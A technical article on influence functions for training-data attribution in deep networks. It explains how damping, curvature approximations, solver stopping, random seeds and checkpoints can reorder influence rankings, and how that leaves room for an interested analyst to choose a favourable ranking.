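# How noisy influence-function estimates in deep networks lower the cost of manipulation

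## What an influence score is and which choices go into it

An influence function estimates how much each training example contributed to what a fitted model does. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly on small datasets and simple regressions, to find data points with an outsized effect on the fit. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, and researchers now use it and its descendants to trace a neural network's output back to its training data. The calculation gives each training example a number, called its influence score, and sorting the examples by score gives an influence ranking.

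*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists selecting training data, detecting wrong labels and compensating copyright holders among the uses of these rankings. When a ranking decides who gets paid, somebody has a reason to prefer one order over another. In deep networks, one dataset can yield several different rankings because competent analysts disagree about some of the settings used in the calculation. An interested party might therefore be able to get a favorable ranking just by picking settings, without tampering with the data or the model.

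### The formula

An influence score estimates how much a model's loss on a test example would change if a given training example were removed from the training set. Leave-one-out retraining measures this change directly by deleting the training example, training again and comparing the two losses on the test example. Doing this for every example in a training set of n examples takes n extra training runs. Influence functions use calculus to estimate the change without retraining.

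A model with parameters $\theta$ has loss $L(z,\theta)$ on an example $z$. Its average loss over the $n$ training examples $z_i$ is $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. The goal of training is to find the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise $R$.

1. Give one training example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimiser moves to $\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\,[R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)]$. Setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ cancels the example's share of the average, which is the same as leaving it out.

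2. Differentiate the minimiser. At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$. Expand this around $\hat\theta$, where $\nabla R$ is already zero, and keep only first-order terms. What remains is $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. Hence

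$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

3. Apply the chain rule to the loss on the test example, which changes at the rate $-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ per unit of extra weight. Multiply by $-1/n$ to get the effect of removal. The minus signs cancel, and the test loss rises by about $\frac{1}{n}I(z,z_{\text{test}})$, with

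$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})=\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

From here on, $I$ is the influence score, and a positive score means that the training example helped, so the test loss would be higher without it. Papers use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign from the third step, so their positive scores mark harmful examples, and the review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) follows them. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a paper on language models, gives helpful examples positive scores. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) copies Koh and Liang's formula but gives the effect of removal the opposite sign. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check the sign convention first,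 since a wrong sign reverses the ranking.

The first of the three factors, the training gradient, measures how strongly and in which direction the training example pushes the parameters. It is large for examples the model fits badly, so outliers tend to get large positive or negative scores. The test gradient measures which parameter changes would make the test prediction worse. The inverse Hessian accounts for how each parameter change affects the loss on the rest of the training set, so a push moves the parameters a long way in directions where that loss hardly changes. Koh and Liang showed that the inverse Hessian matters by training a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and dropping this factor from the formula. Every training image with the test image's label then came out as helpful and every other image as harmful. With the full formula, many images with the same label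 came out as harmful.

A model with one parameter illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and $\theta$ is fitted by minimising the average of $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$. The fitted $\theta$ is the mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. For a test value of 5, the score of each training value $z$ is $(3-5)(3-z)$, which is 6 for the value 6, −2 for the value 2 and −4 for the value 1. Dividing by three gives the predicted effect of removal on the test loss: removing the 6 raises it by 2.00, removing the 2 lowers it by 0.67 and removing the 1 lowers it by 1.33. Refitting gives a rise of 4.13 and falls of 0.88 and 1.50. The predicted order is right, but the sizes are off, badly so for the 6, because deleting a third of the data is not a small change in weight.

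In a more realistic case, Koh and Liang predicted hospital readmission for diabetic patients. They first removed 20 of the 24 young children from the data, leaving three who had been readmitted and one who had not. The resulting model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these, the influence scores identified the cause of the error, as the four training children had scores 30 to 40 times as large in magnitude as those of the next most influential patients. The child who had not been readmitted had a strongly positive score, and the other three had strongly negative ones.

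### What the derivation assumes

The hospital model was a logistic regression, which suits influence functions. The derivation assumes that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions. When Koh and Liang retrained such a model on handwritten digits 500 times, leaving out a different high-scoring image each time, the actual changes in test loss closely matched the predicted ones.

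The loss of a deep network is not convex, and it typically has no unique minimum. When a network has more parameters than training examples, many parameter vectors usually give equally low loss, and the starting point affects which one training finds. Training also usually stops before it converges, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, because engineers stop early to save computation and avoid overfitting. The Hessian can then have zero or negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions where the loss surface is flat or curves downwards. If any eigenvalue is zero, the Hessian has no inverse. If some are negative and none are zero, the inverse exists, but the formula no longer describes a step to a minimum. Differentiability is a smaller problem. Koh and Liang replaced the kinked loss of a support vector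 machine, a classical linear classifier, with a smooth approximation, and their predictions then correlated at 0.95 with the results of retraining.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive number λ to the diagonal of the Hessian, large enough to make every eigenvalue positive. Koh and Liang did this with λ = 0.01 for a small convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. For its 100 most influential examples, predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.86. The network had only 2,616 parameters, and Basu and colleagues knew of few other deep networks on which influence estimation had worked. Later authors often also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, an approximation that treats the network as linear in its parameters near the current point. For the usual losses, $G$ never has negative eigenvalues. The middle factor then becomes $(G+\lambda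 \mathbf{1})^{-1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix.

These repairs change the question. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones;
- damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters;
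- retraining also finishes whatever training the first run left undone;
- the formula is only a linear approximation;
- the numerical solver for the inverse is inexact.

The first three parts dominated on every task Bae and colleagues tried. They call these parts gaps rather than errors, because each reflects a different question and not a mistake in the arithmetic. On their account, the scores are a good estimate of something narrower, the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the model would respond to a change in one example's weight if its other predictions and its parameters had to stay close to where they are. The function's definition includes λ, which sets how close they must stay. Two analysts who use different values of λ are therefore asking slightly different questions, and their answers can disagree even if both are computed correctly.

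### The practical variants

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so nobody inverts it directly. The main methods differ in how they avoid the inversion.

- Conjugate gradient treats the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient as the solution to a minimisation problem and improves its answer step by step, passing over the whole training set each time.
- LiSSA reaches the same product through a recursion that looks at the curvature on a small random batch at each step, often for thousands of steps.
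- EK-FAC assumes that the layers of the network do not interact, builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices and then corrects the eigenvalues. Grosse and colleagues applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.
- TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, replaces the network with a linear approximation, shrinks the gradients by random projection, applies a known formula for logistic regression and averages over several models.
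- TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, does without the Hessian. It multiplies the training gradient by the test gradient at several checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters from the course of training) and adds up the results: $\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate.

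*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, groups Gauss-Newton methods, TRAK and TracIn under gradient-based attribution, but TracIn defines influence differently from the other two. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the methods before TracIn define influence through changes to the training set, while TracIn holds the training set fixed and tracks how the parameters change during training. If a training set contains two copies of an influential document, deleting one may do almost nothing, and a leave-one-out score for either copy should be near zero. TracIn assigns influence to both. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage of their method, but an analyst who cares about the effect of deletion could reasonably want the low score.

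### Two yardsticks

Leave-one-out retraining, the older check on a set of scores, requires choosing where retraining starts. For each deleted image, Koh and Liang continued training their convolutional network from the trained parameters for another 30,000 steps instead of retraining it from scratch. Continuing from the trained parameters is closer to what the formula describes.

The newer check is the Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. It tests whether the scores predict what happens when the training set changes by a lot. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of one size, and train a model on each. Record the output $f(z_{\text{test}};\theta_{S_j})$ that each model gives on the test example, where $f$ is some number that rises with the model's confidence in the correct answer. Then predict each output by adding up the scores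 $\tau_i$ of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ (Spearman's) between the two lists:

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(z_{\text{test}};\theta_{S_j})\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\sum_{i:\,z_i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big).$$

A value of 1 means that the scores rank the retrained models perfectly, and 0 means that they give no information about the ranking. Researchers usually average the LDS over many test examples. Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each to reduce the effect of randomness in training, so a single evaluation took 500 training runs.

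### From dataset to published ranking

Wang and colleagues varied the settings of the common methods one or two at a time and found that most methods were sensitive to at least some of these settings. They also note that benchmark studies largely reuse the settings from the papers that proposed each method, and that few of those papers include guidance on choosing them. The table also includes decisions that come before and after the ones they studied.

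| Decision | Options, with examples from published work |
|---|---|
| Network and training recipe | Architecture, depth, width, weight decay, length of training |
| Training run | Random seed for the initial parameters, order of the data |
| Checkpoint | The last one, an earlier epoch, or several; Pruthi and colleagues took every 30th on an image task |
| Parameters in the calculation | All of them, the last layer only (Pruthi and colleagues), or one type of layer (Grosse and colleagues) |
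| Test examples | A single prediction, a handful, or the average over a validation set |
| Output to explain | The test loss, or the log-odds of the correct class (Park and colleagues) |
| Method | Influence function, TRAK, TracIn and others |
| Curvature matrix | Hessian, Gauss-Newton, Fisher information, or none |
| Damping λ | 0.01 (Koh and Liang), 0.001 (Basu and colleagues), or any other positive value |
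| Solver | Number of iterations; for LiSSA also the scaling, the depth of the recursion and the number of repeats |
| Random projection | Number of dimensions to keep, and the draw of the random matrix |
| Models to average over | One, or many |
| Candidate examples | The whole training set, or a shortlist from a keyword filter (Grosse and colleagues) |
| Treatment of the scores | Raw, rescaled to a common spread, or with small values set to zero |

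A setting is one choice for each decision in this table. It is defensible if a competent analyst could justify it without having seen the ranking it produces. Computing budgets rule out some settings, and some combinations make no sense (TracIn needs no damping). Even so, five decisions with three acceptable values each give 243 settings. How much the ranking changes between them has to be measured, but changing the damping in particular can change it a lot.

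### Error, choice and randomness

Three complaints about influence scores are easily confused. The first is error, meaning that the scores disagree with what retraining would show. The second is dependence on the analyst's choices, where the ranking changes with λ or the checkpoint even though the data are the same. The third is randomness between runs, where repeating the same recipe with a new seed produces a different model and so a different ranking. Park and colleagues note that the training data can't explain differences of this third kind, because the data did not change. From here on, "noise" means the second and third of these, not the first.

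Ranking training examples alphabetically by file name would be a useless measure of influence, but it would leave the analyst no choice, because everyone would get the same list. A method that is right on average can still leave plenty of choice. Suppose the true effects of examples A and B are 2 and 1. If half of the defensible settings score A at 4 and B at 0, and the other half score A at 0 and B at 2, the average scores match the true effects, but an analyst can put either example on top by choosing the settings.

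Real methods fall somewhere in between. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a mathematical analysis of models with fewer parameters than training examples, finds that TRAK's linear approximation adds substantial error to the scores, but that they still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. So a large error in the scores doesn't necessarily give an analyst much room to rearrange the top of a ranking. That room depends on how much the rankings differ across defensible settings. The random seed counts as one of these settings, because an analyst can train ten models with different seeds and choose which one to keep.

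## Damping and curvature approximation can reorder a ranking

Changing the damping term λ can swap two training examples in an influence ranking, even if the data, the model and the test example stay the same and the arithmetic is exact. This is because λ changes how much each direction in parameter space counts towards the score.

### The damped score, one direction at a time

The Hessian of a model with $p$ parameters has $p$ perpendicular eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_p$. Each one is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue $h_j$ measures how sharply the training loss curves along it. The loss rises quickly along a direction with a large eigenvalue (a steep direction) and hardly changes along one with a small eigenvalue (a flat direction). Let $a_j$ be the component of the test gradient along $u_j$, and $b_j$ the component of the training gradient. Damping adds λ to every eigenvalue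 and leaves the eigenvectors as they are, so the damped score is a sum over directions:

$$I_\lambda(z,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{a_j\,b_j}{h_j+\lambda}.$$

Each direction contributes the product of the two gradients' components along it, multiplied by a weight of $1/(h_j+\lambda)$. When λ is close to zero, the flat directions have very large weights, and examples whose gradients point along them tend to get the most extreme scores. As λ grows, the weights become more equal. Once λ is far larger than every eigenvalue, all the weights are about $1/\lambda$, and the ranking is the same as ranking by the dot product of the two gradients, without the Hessian.

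Equal weights favour examples that act along high-curvature directions, because gradients are usually larger there. This is true by definition for the empirical Fisher matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian. That matrix is the average over the training set of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose, so each eigenvalue equals the average squared component of the training gradients along its eigenvector.

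The top-ranked example can change even when there are only two directions. Suppose the curvature matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the test gradient is (1, 1). Example A has gradient (1, 0), which lies entirely along the steep direction, and example B has gradient (0, 0.1), which lies entirely along the flat one.

| λ | Weight of the steep direction | Weight of the flat direction | Score of A | Score of B |
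|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 90.9 | 1.00 | 9.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 9.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

B leads for every λ below 0.1, and A leads for every λ above it. None of the three values is plainly wrong. An analyst could defend 0.001 because it stays closest to the undamped formula, 0.1 because it lies between the two eigenvalues, and 1 because it stops a direction that the training data barely constrain from deciding the result. (Each value also answers a slightly different question, as Bae and colleagues showed.)

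If one example has a larger product $a_jb_j$ than another in every direction, it ranks higher for every λ. Otherwise their order may depend on λ, and with $d$ distinct eigenvalues they can change places up to $d-1$ times as λ increases. These swaps happen when λ is comparable in size to the eigenvalues. The ranking barely changes while λ stays far below the smallest eigenvalue that matters or far above the largest. Moving λ from 0.001 to 0.1 can therefore reorder the ranking for one network and leave it unchanged for another.

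### Published values of λ

Published defaults for λ vary widely. Wang and colleagues collected them from the papers that proposed each method: 0 for TRAK, 0.00001 for influence functions that invert the last layer's Hessian explicitly, 0.001 for LiSSA and 0.01 for conjugate gradient. LoGra, a newer method that, like TRAK, projects gradients to fewer dimensions, uses 0.001. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses 0.00000001 for K-FAC, a version of EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, and cites earlier work for the choice. An analyst can therefore cite a published precedent for setting λ to 0, or for nonzero values as far apart as 0.00000001 and 0.01.

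The same damping value λ can also have different effects in different software. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* adds λ to the curvature of the average training loss, while TRAK's public code adds it to the curvature of the summed loss, which is larger by a factor of the dataset size. With 50,000 training examples, a λ of 0.01 in the first is equivalent to 500 in the second. Someone who copies λ from one program to the other unknowingly changes the damping by a factor of 50,000.

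### How far damping moves the LDS

The largest test of these choices is the one by Wang and colleagues. They examined influence functions (with explicit inversion, conjugate gradient and LiSSA), TracIn, TRAK and LoGra on three pairs of dataset and model:

- MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a multilayer perceptron, which is a plain fully connected network;
- CIFAR-2, a two-class set of small photographs, with the convolutional network ResNet-9;
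- WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the language model GPT-2.

In each experiment they searched a grid of values, left all other settings at their defaults and computed the LDS from 50 retrained models.

For influence functions with conjugate gradient, raising the damping λ from 0.0001 to 0.01, the method's default, tripled the LDS. An analyst could innocently choose the smaller value to stay close to the undamped formula and get much worse scores.

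The LDS usually rises with λ to a single peak and then falls. Wang and colleagues also prove that, under technical assumptions, a little damping is better than none for most test examples that resemble the training data. The proof uses a smoother version of the LDS, which replaces rank correlation with ordinary correlation and uses all subsets of a given size instead of a sample.

Locating the peak is harder because the best settings differ between datasets and models. This is true of the checkpoint, and λ shows a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues plotted LDS against λ from about $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-6}$ for logistic regression on MNIST, with gradients projected to 512 dimensions. For a multilayer perceptron on the same digits with the same number of dimensions, they plotted it from 0.01 to 1, which does not overlap with the first range. For ResNet-9, the range extended to 10,000. A value's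 success in one published study is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another model, though the study is still easy to cite.

### Damping and projection depend on each other

In TRAK and LoGra, how much λ matters depends on the number of dimensions that the random projection keeps. Park and colleagues found that keeping more dimensions in TRAK sometimes lowered the LDS, even though it preserves more information about the gradients. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning of λ. With 8,192 dimensions, TRAK did badly when there was little damping, but with a well-chosen λ the larger projection gave a higher LDS than a smaller one. They think the projected curvature matrix gets closer to singular as the number of dimensions grows, which makes its inverse very sensitive to λ.

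Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, work out how many dimensions are enough. The answer depends on a quantity called the effective dimension,

$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda}.$$

A direction counts almost fully toward the effective dimension if its eigenvalue is much larger than λ, and hardly at all if its eigenvalue is much smaller. In the example with A and B, the effective dimension is 1.91 at λ = 0.001, 1.00 at λ = 0.1 and 0.51 at λ = 1. Both directions count almost fully at λ = 0.001, but the flat direction contributes little at the two larger values.

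Hu and colleagues prove that a random projection approximates the damped scores well if the number of dimensions it keeps is a large enough multiple of $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. Without damping, no guarantee on the relative error is possible unless the projection keeps at least as many dimensions as the rank of the curvature matrix. In a network with more parameters than training examples, that rank is typically close to the number of training examples. TRAK's defaults of zero damping and 512 dimensions therefore fall outside the guarantee for any such network with more than a few hundred training examples. Its rankings may still be useful, since typical cases can be fine even when a worst-case guarantee fails.

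Random projection adds a further error when a test gradient has parts outside the space spanned by the training gradients. If the curvature matrix is the empirical Fisher, these parts contribute nothing to a training example's exact score, but a random projection lets them leak into the score. Hu and colleagues' upper bound on this leakage contains a term that grows with $1/\lambda^2$, so a small λ leaves more room for the random draw of the projection matrix to affect the ranking. The actual leakage may be much smaller than the bound.

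### A rule for choosing λ without retraining

Tuning λ by LDS means retraining the model many times. Wang and colleagues propose a cheaper rule that needs only the model already trained on the full dataset. For a test example, let $a_j$ now be the component of the gradient of the output $f$ along direction $j$, and let $h_j$ be the eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher matrix. Their definitions, written in the eigenbasis, are

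$$t_k=\sum_j\frac{h_j\,a_j^2}{(h_j+\lambda)^k},\qquad \xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\,t_3}}.$$

The number $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1. It is the mean of the weights $1/(h_j+\lambda)$ divided by their root mean square, where directions that matter more for the test example count for more in both averages. It is close to 1 when heavy damping has made the weights nearly equal. It is lower when directions that together matter little for the test example have far larger weights than the rest.

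The rule has three steps:

1. List some candidate values of λ.
2. For each candidate, compute $\xi$ on a set of test examples and take the average.
3. Choose the candidate whose average is closest to 0.5.

The justification is a theorem that the smoother version of the LDS still rises with λ as long as $\xi$ is smaller than a second number. That number depends on how retrained models behave, so it takes a lot of compute to calculate. Wang and colleagues instead use a fixed cut-off of 0.5. They chose it because $\xi$ rises steeply around that value as λ increases, and because it worked in their experiments. Cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

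The rule was tested in six settings: logistic regression on MNIST with and without projection, a multilayer perceptron on MNIST with two sizes of projection, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, and a Music Transformer on MAESTRO, a collection of piano performances. The chosen λ generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and often came close to the best value. The rule also worked for TRAK, although the theorem does not directly cover it. A simpler rule sets λ to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues, but no single percentile worked in every setting.

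The theorem gives a sufficient condition for the LDS to rise, but the LDS may keep rising after the condition fails, so the theorem doesn't prove that 0.5 is the right cut-off. The proof that a little damping helps also rests on assumptions that Wang and colleagues admit do not always strictly hold. Two analysts who follow the rule can still get different values of λ if they average over different test examples or keep different numbers of dimensions. The rule also covers only λ, so analysts still have to choose the curvature matrix, the seed and the checkpoint.

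### A change in LDS is not a measured change in rank

The LDS compares sums of scores with the outputs of retrained models. Those sums depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, so the threefold change in LDS does not measure how much the ranking changed.

Suppose four training examples have scores of 10, 3, 2 and 1 under one λ, and 4, 3, 2.5 and 1 under another, so that their ranking is the same. Under the first λ, the first and fourth examples have a larger total than the second and third, 11 against 5. Under the second λ, they have a smaller total, 5 against 5.5. The LDS can therefore change even when the ranking stays the same. Rankings can also differ when the LDS is the same. The LDS usually has a single peak as λ varies, so a λ that is too small and one that is too large can give equal LDS values but quite different rankings.

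Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the LDS unchanged, so a change in the LDS means the scores changed by more than a common rescaling. A reordering is then likely, especially when the LDS triples, but which examples moved and how far can't be determined from the LDS alone.

A direct measure would compare two rankings that differ only in λ and report their rank correlation or how many of their top ten examples they share. None of the studies discussed here reports such a figure, though a few come close. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, used the exact inverse Hessian of a small convolutional network on handwritten characters and observed that small changes in damping "change the influence scores a lot". They don't quantify the change or report its effect on ranks.

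Two more recent studies found milder effects. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied λ from 0.005 to 0.1 in a two-layer network with EK-FAC and measured how well the predicted effects of removing groups of examples correlated with the results of retraining. The correlation stayed nearly constant for two of the four methods compared, including the one the paper proposes, and was somewhat less stable for the other two. This correlation, too, measures accuracy, and the twentyfold range of λ is narrow compared with the range of published defaults.

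In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and marked which training sentences contained a certain grammatical phenomenon, such as a reflexive pronoun. For pairs of test sentences, one grammatical and one not, they ranked the training sentences by how much more they influenced the grammatical one. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 changed the share of top-ten sentences with the phenomenon by at most 3.6 percentage points, across four phenomena and three versions of the curvature calculation. This choice of λ hardly matters to someone who only wants relevant sentences, but it might matter a good deal to someone who wrote one of them, because two top tens can contain the same share of relevant sentences and have no sentence in common.

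### Cheaper curvature matrices

Damping changes the weights by adding a constant to every eigenvalue. A curvature approximation changes both the eigenvalues and the directions, and the effect on the scores can be large. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured it on networks small enough for the exact Hessian. They trained multilayer perceptrons on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and simplified the Hessian in four steps:

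1. The Gauss-Newton matrix treats the network as linear in its parameters.
2. The block-diagonal version also ignores interactions between layers.
3. EK-FAC also builds each layer's directions from two much smaller matrices.
4. K-FAC also leaves out the correction of the eigenvalues.

Each setting took about 5,000 training runs (100 subsets with 50 seeds each). The LDS mostly decreased in the order listed. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix had similar scores, the highest of the group, and K-FAC had the lowest. Longer training narrowed the gaps, greater depth widened them, and width made little difference.

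The step that lowered LDS the most depended on how long the network had trained. After 10 epochs (passes over the training set), replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for about 72% of the total drop in LDS. After 1,000 epochs it accounted for only 5%, and the largest share, 47%, came from ignoring interactions between layers. So an analyst can't assume that a shortcut that is harmless in one network will be harmless in another, or even at a later checkpoint of the same network.

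To keep the comparison fair, Hong and colleagues used no damping. They discarded every eigenvalue smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude and inverted the rest. They did not test other cut-offs, so we don't know how much the results depend on this one. An analyst can also vary the cut-off. In the example with A and B, a cut-off of 0.1 would remove the flat direction and give B a score of zero.

### The number of solver steps acts like damping

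Iterative solvers such as LiSSA avoid these simplifications, but they introduce another choice, which is when to stop. Started from zero with step size $\alpha$, and ignoring the randomness of small batches, a solver of this kind has given direction $j$ the following weight after $K$ steps:

$$\frac{1-\big(1-\alpha(h_j+\lambda)\big)^K}{h_j+\lambda}.$$

Steep directions reach their final weight within a few steps. Flat directions take much longer, and until then their weight is close to $\alpha K$, well below its final value. With the same eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, λ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.5, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.49 after 10 steps. After 1,000 steps, A still scores 1.00, but B scores 9.05, close to the exact 9.09. Stopping early affects the order in the same way as raising λ, although a paper would report λ = 0.001 in both cases.

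Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call this effect implicit damping. Their paper, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, proposes an algorithm, ASTRA, to reduce it. ASTRA uses the EK-FAC matrix to rescale each step of the solver, so that flat and steep directions converge at more similar speeds. If ASTRA starts from zero with a step size of 1 and uses the same λ for both matrices, its first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and later steps improve on it. ASTRA needs hundreds of steps, while the plain solver can need thousands. On a convolutional network, ASTRA scores averaged over several trained models reached an LDS of 0.6, against 0.25 for EK-FAC.

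The same team split the solver's answer into parts with different levels of curvature to find out which directions the improvement came from. The low-curvature parts were essential for good scores, which seems to support a small λ, but the threefold gain from raising λ to 0.01 seems to support a larger one. Koh and co-authors' 2019 study of groups of training examples, which Wang, Deng and colleagues cite, also found that a larger λ brought predicted effects closer to the actual ones. The results are compatible if moderately flat directions carry useful information and the flattest add mostly numerical error. In that case, the LDS curve should have a single peak. Neither team tested this explanation, so an analyst can still cite good research for either raising or lowering λ.

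### Does better approximation narrow the spread?

Rank agreement has been measured directly for curvature approximations, but not for damping. Sindlinger and colleagues held λ at 0.1. For each grammatical phenomenon, they took 16 pairs of test sentences and computed the rank correlation between the scores that different versions of K-FAC and EK-FAC gave to the training sentences with that phenomenon.

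| What differs between the two calculations | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Eigenvalue correction (EK-FAC against K-FAC) | 0.97 or higher |
| Applying the curvature before projecting the gradients, or in the same step | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| Compressing the test gradients to score many at once, against the other two schemes | 0.20 to 0.75 |

The last row concerns a shortcut that Grosse and colleagues introduced for large language models. After each test gradient is multiplied by the inverse curvature, the shortcut replaces the result with a simpler matrix, so that a single pass over the training data can score a whole batch of test examples. Grosse and colleagues reported only a small error from it, but in this comparison it reordered the sentences far more than the eigenvalue correction did. The ordinary correlation between the scores was higher, at 0.55 to 0.85, which suggests the calculations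 agreed better about the extreme scores than about the rest. The quality of the top ten was only slightly worse, never more than 6 percentage points behind the best scheme. Sindlinger and colleagues treat the figures as a rough guide because they had only 16 pairs per phenomenon.

The near-perfect agreement between EK-FAC and K-FAC is surprising because Hong and colleagues found that the eigenvalue correction made a clear difference to the LDS. Heavy damping may explain part of the contrast by bringing different approximations closer together. If λ is larger than most of the eigenvalues, then $h_j+\lambda$ is close to λ whether or not the eigenvalue is accurate, so correcting it changes little. But the networks and tasks also differed, so this is a guess.

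Larger differences between methods give an analyst more room to choose. Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC with TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, and with GradSim, which uses no curvature. K-FAC found the most relevant sentences for all four grammatical phenomena, TrackStar did best on factual knowledge, and GradSim was usually the weakest. An analyst would therefore have a good reason to use K-FAC to study a model's grammar and TrackStar to study its facts, and could defend either choice for a test sentence that involves both.

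More accurate methods can reduce some of this variation. If two analysts agree on the Gauss-Newton matrix and on λ, and both run ASTRA until it converges, they get the same scores for the same model up to numerical error. K-FAC and an unconverged LiSSA run could give them different scores. Better methods also make a crude approximation harder to defend when the model is small enough for an accurate one. But analysts would still have to choose λ, and that choice can change the ranking even when the scores are exact, as it does for A and B in the first table.

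## Random seed, data order and checkpoint

Two analysts who use the same method, curvature matrix and λ can still get different rankings if they apply the formula to different models. The gradients and the Hessian depend on the trained parameters, and training on the same dataset can produce many different sets of parameters.

### One dataset, many models

Training a neural network usually involves at least two random steps. The software draws the initial weights and shuffles the training data into small batches, which it processes one at a time. The random seed, a number that starts the software's random number generator, determines both. Because the loss of a deep network has no unique minimum, runs with different seeds end at different parameters, often with almost the same accuracy.

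Equally accurate models can behave differently. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness in each pool. Changing the initial weights often made the predictions of near-best models disagree more than changing the data order did. The study examined predictions and the input features behind them, but not the influence of training examples. Influence scores can differ even between networks that make the same prediction, because the scores also depend on gradients, which can be quite different.

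### Influence as a change in a distribution

When the seed alone can change the test loss, retraining once without an example doesn't isolate that example's effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore define influence over all the models that a training recipe could produce. Let $X$ be a measurement, such as the loss on a test example, of a model trained on the full dataset with a random seed. Let $Y$ be the same measurement for a model trained without the example $z$. The influence of $z$ is then some measure of the difference between the distributions of $X$ and $Y$, and the paper lists three:

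- mean influence, $\mathbb{E}(X)-\mathbb{E}(Y)$;
- variance influence, $\text{Var}(Y)-\text{Var}(X)$;
- Wasserstein influence, $W_2(X,Y)$, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

For two normal distributions, $W_2^2$ is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose the measurement has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 across seeds. Removing example A raises the mean to 11 and leaves the standard deviation at 1. Removing example B raises the mean to 10.5 and the standard deviation to 3. A ranks first by the size of its mean influence (1 against 0.5), but B ranks first by Wasserstein influence, $W_2$ (2.06 against 1).

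Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such a case in a synthetic regression with one input variable. The most influential training point was $x_{30}$ by mean shift and $x_{31}$ by Wasserstein shift. Removing $x_{31}$ changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. On handwritten digits, they also found examples whose removal changed the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes. An analyst could reasonably choose mean shift to measure an example's typical effect, or Wasserstein shift or the change in variance if they want training to be repeatable.

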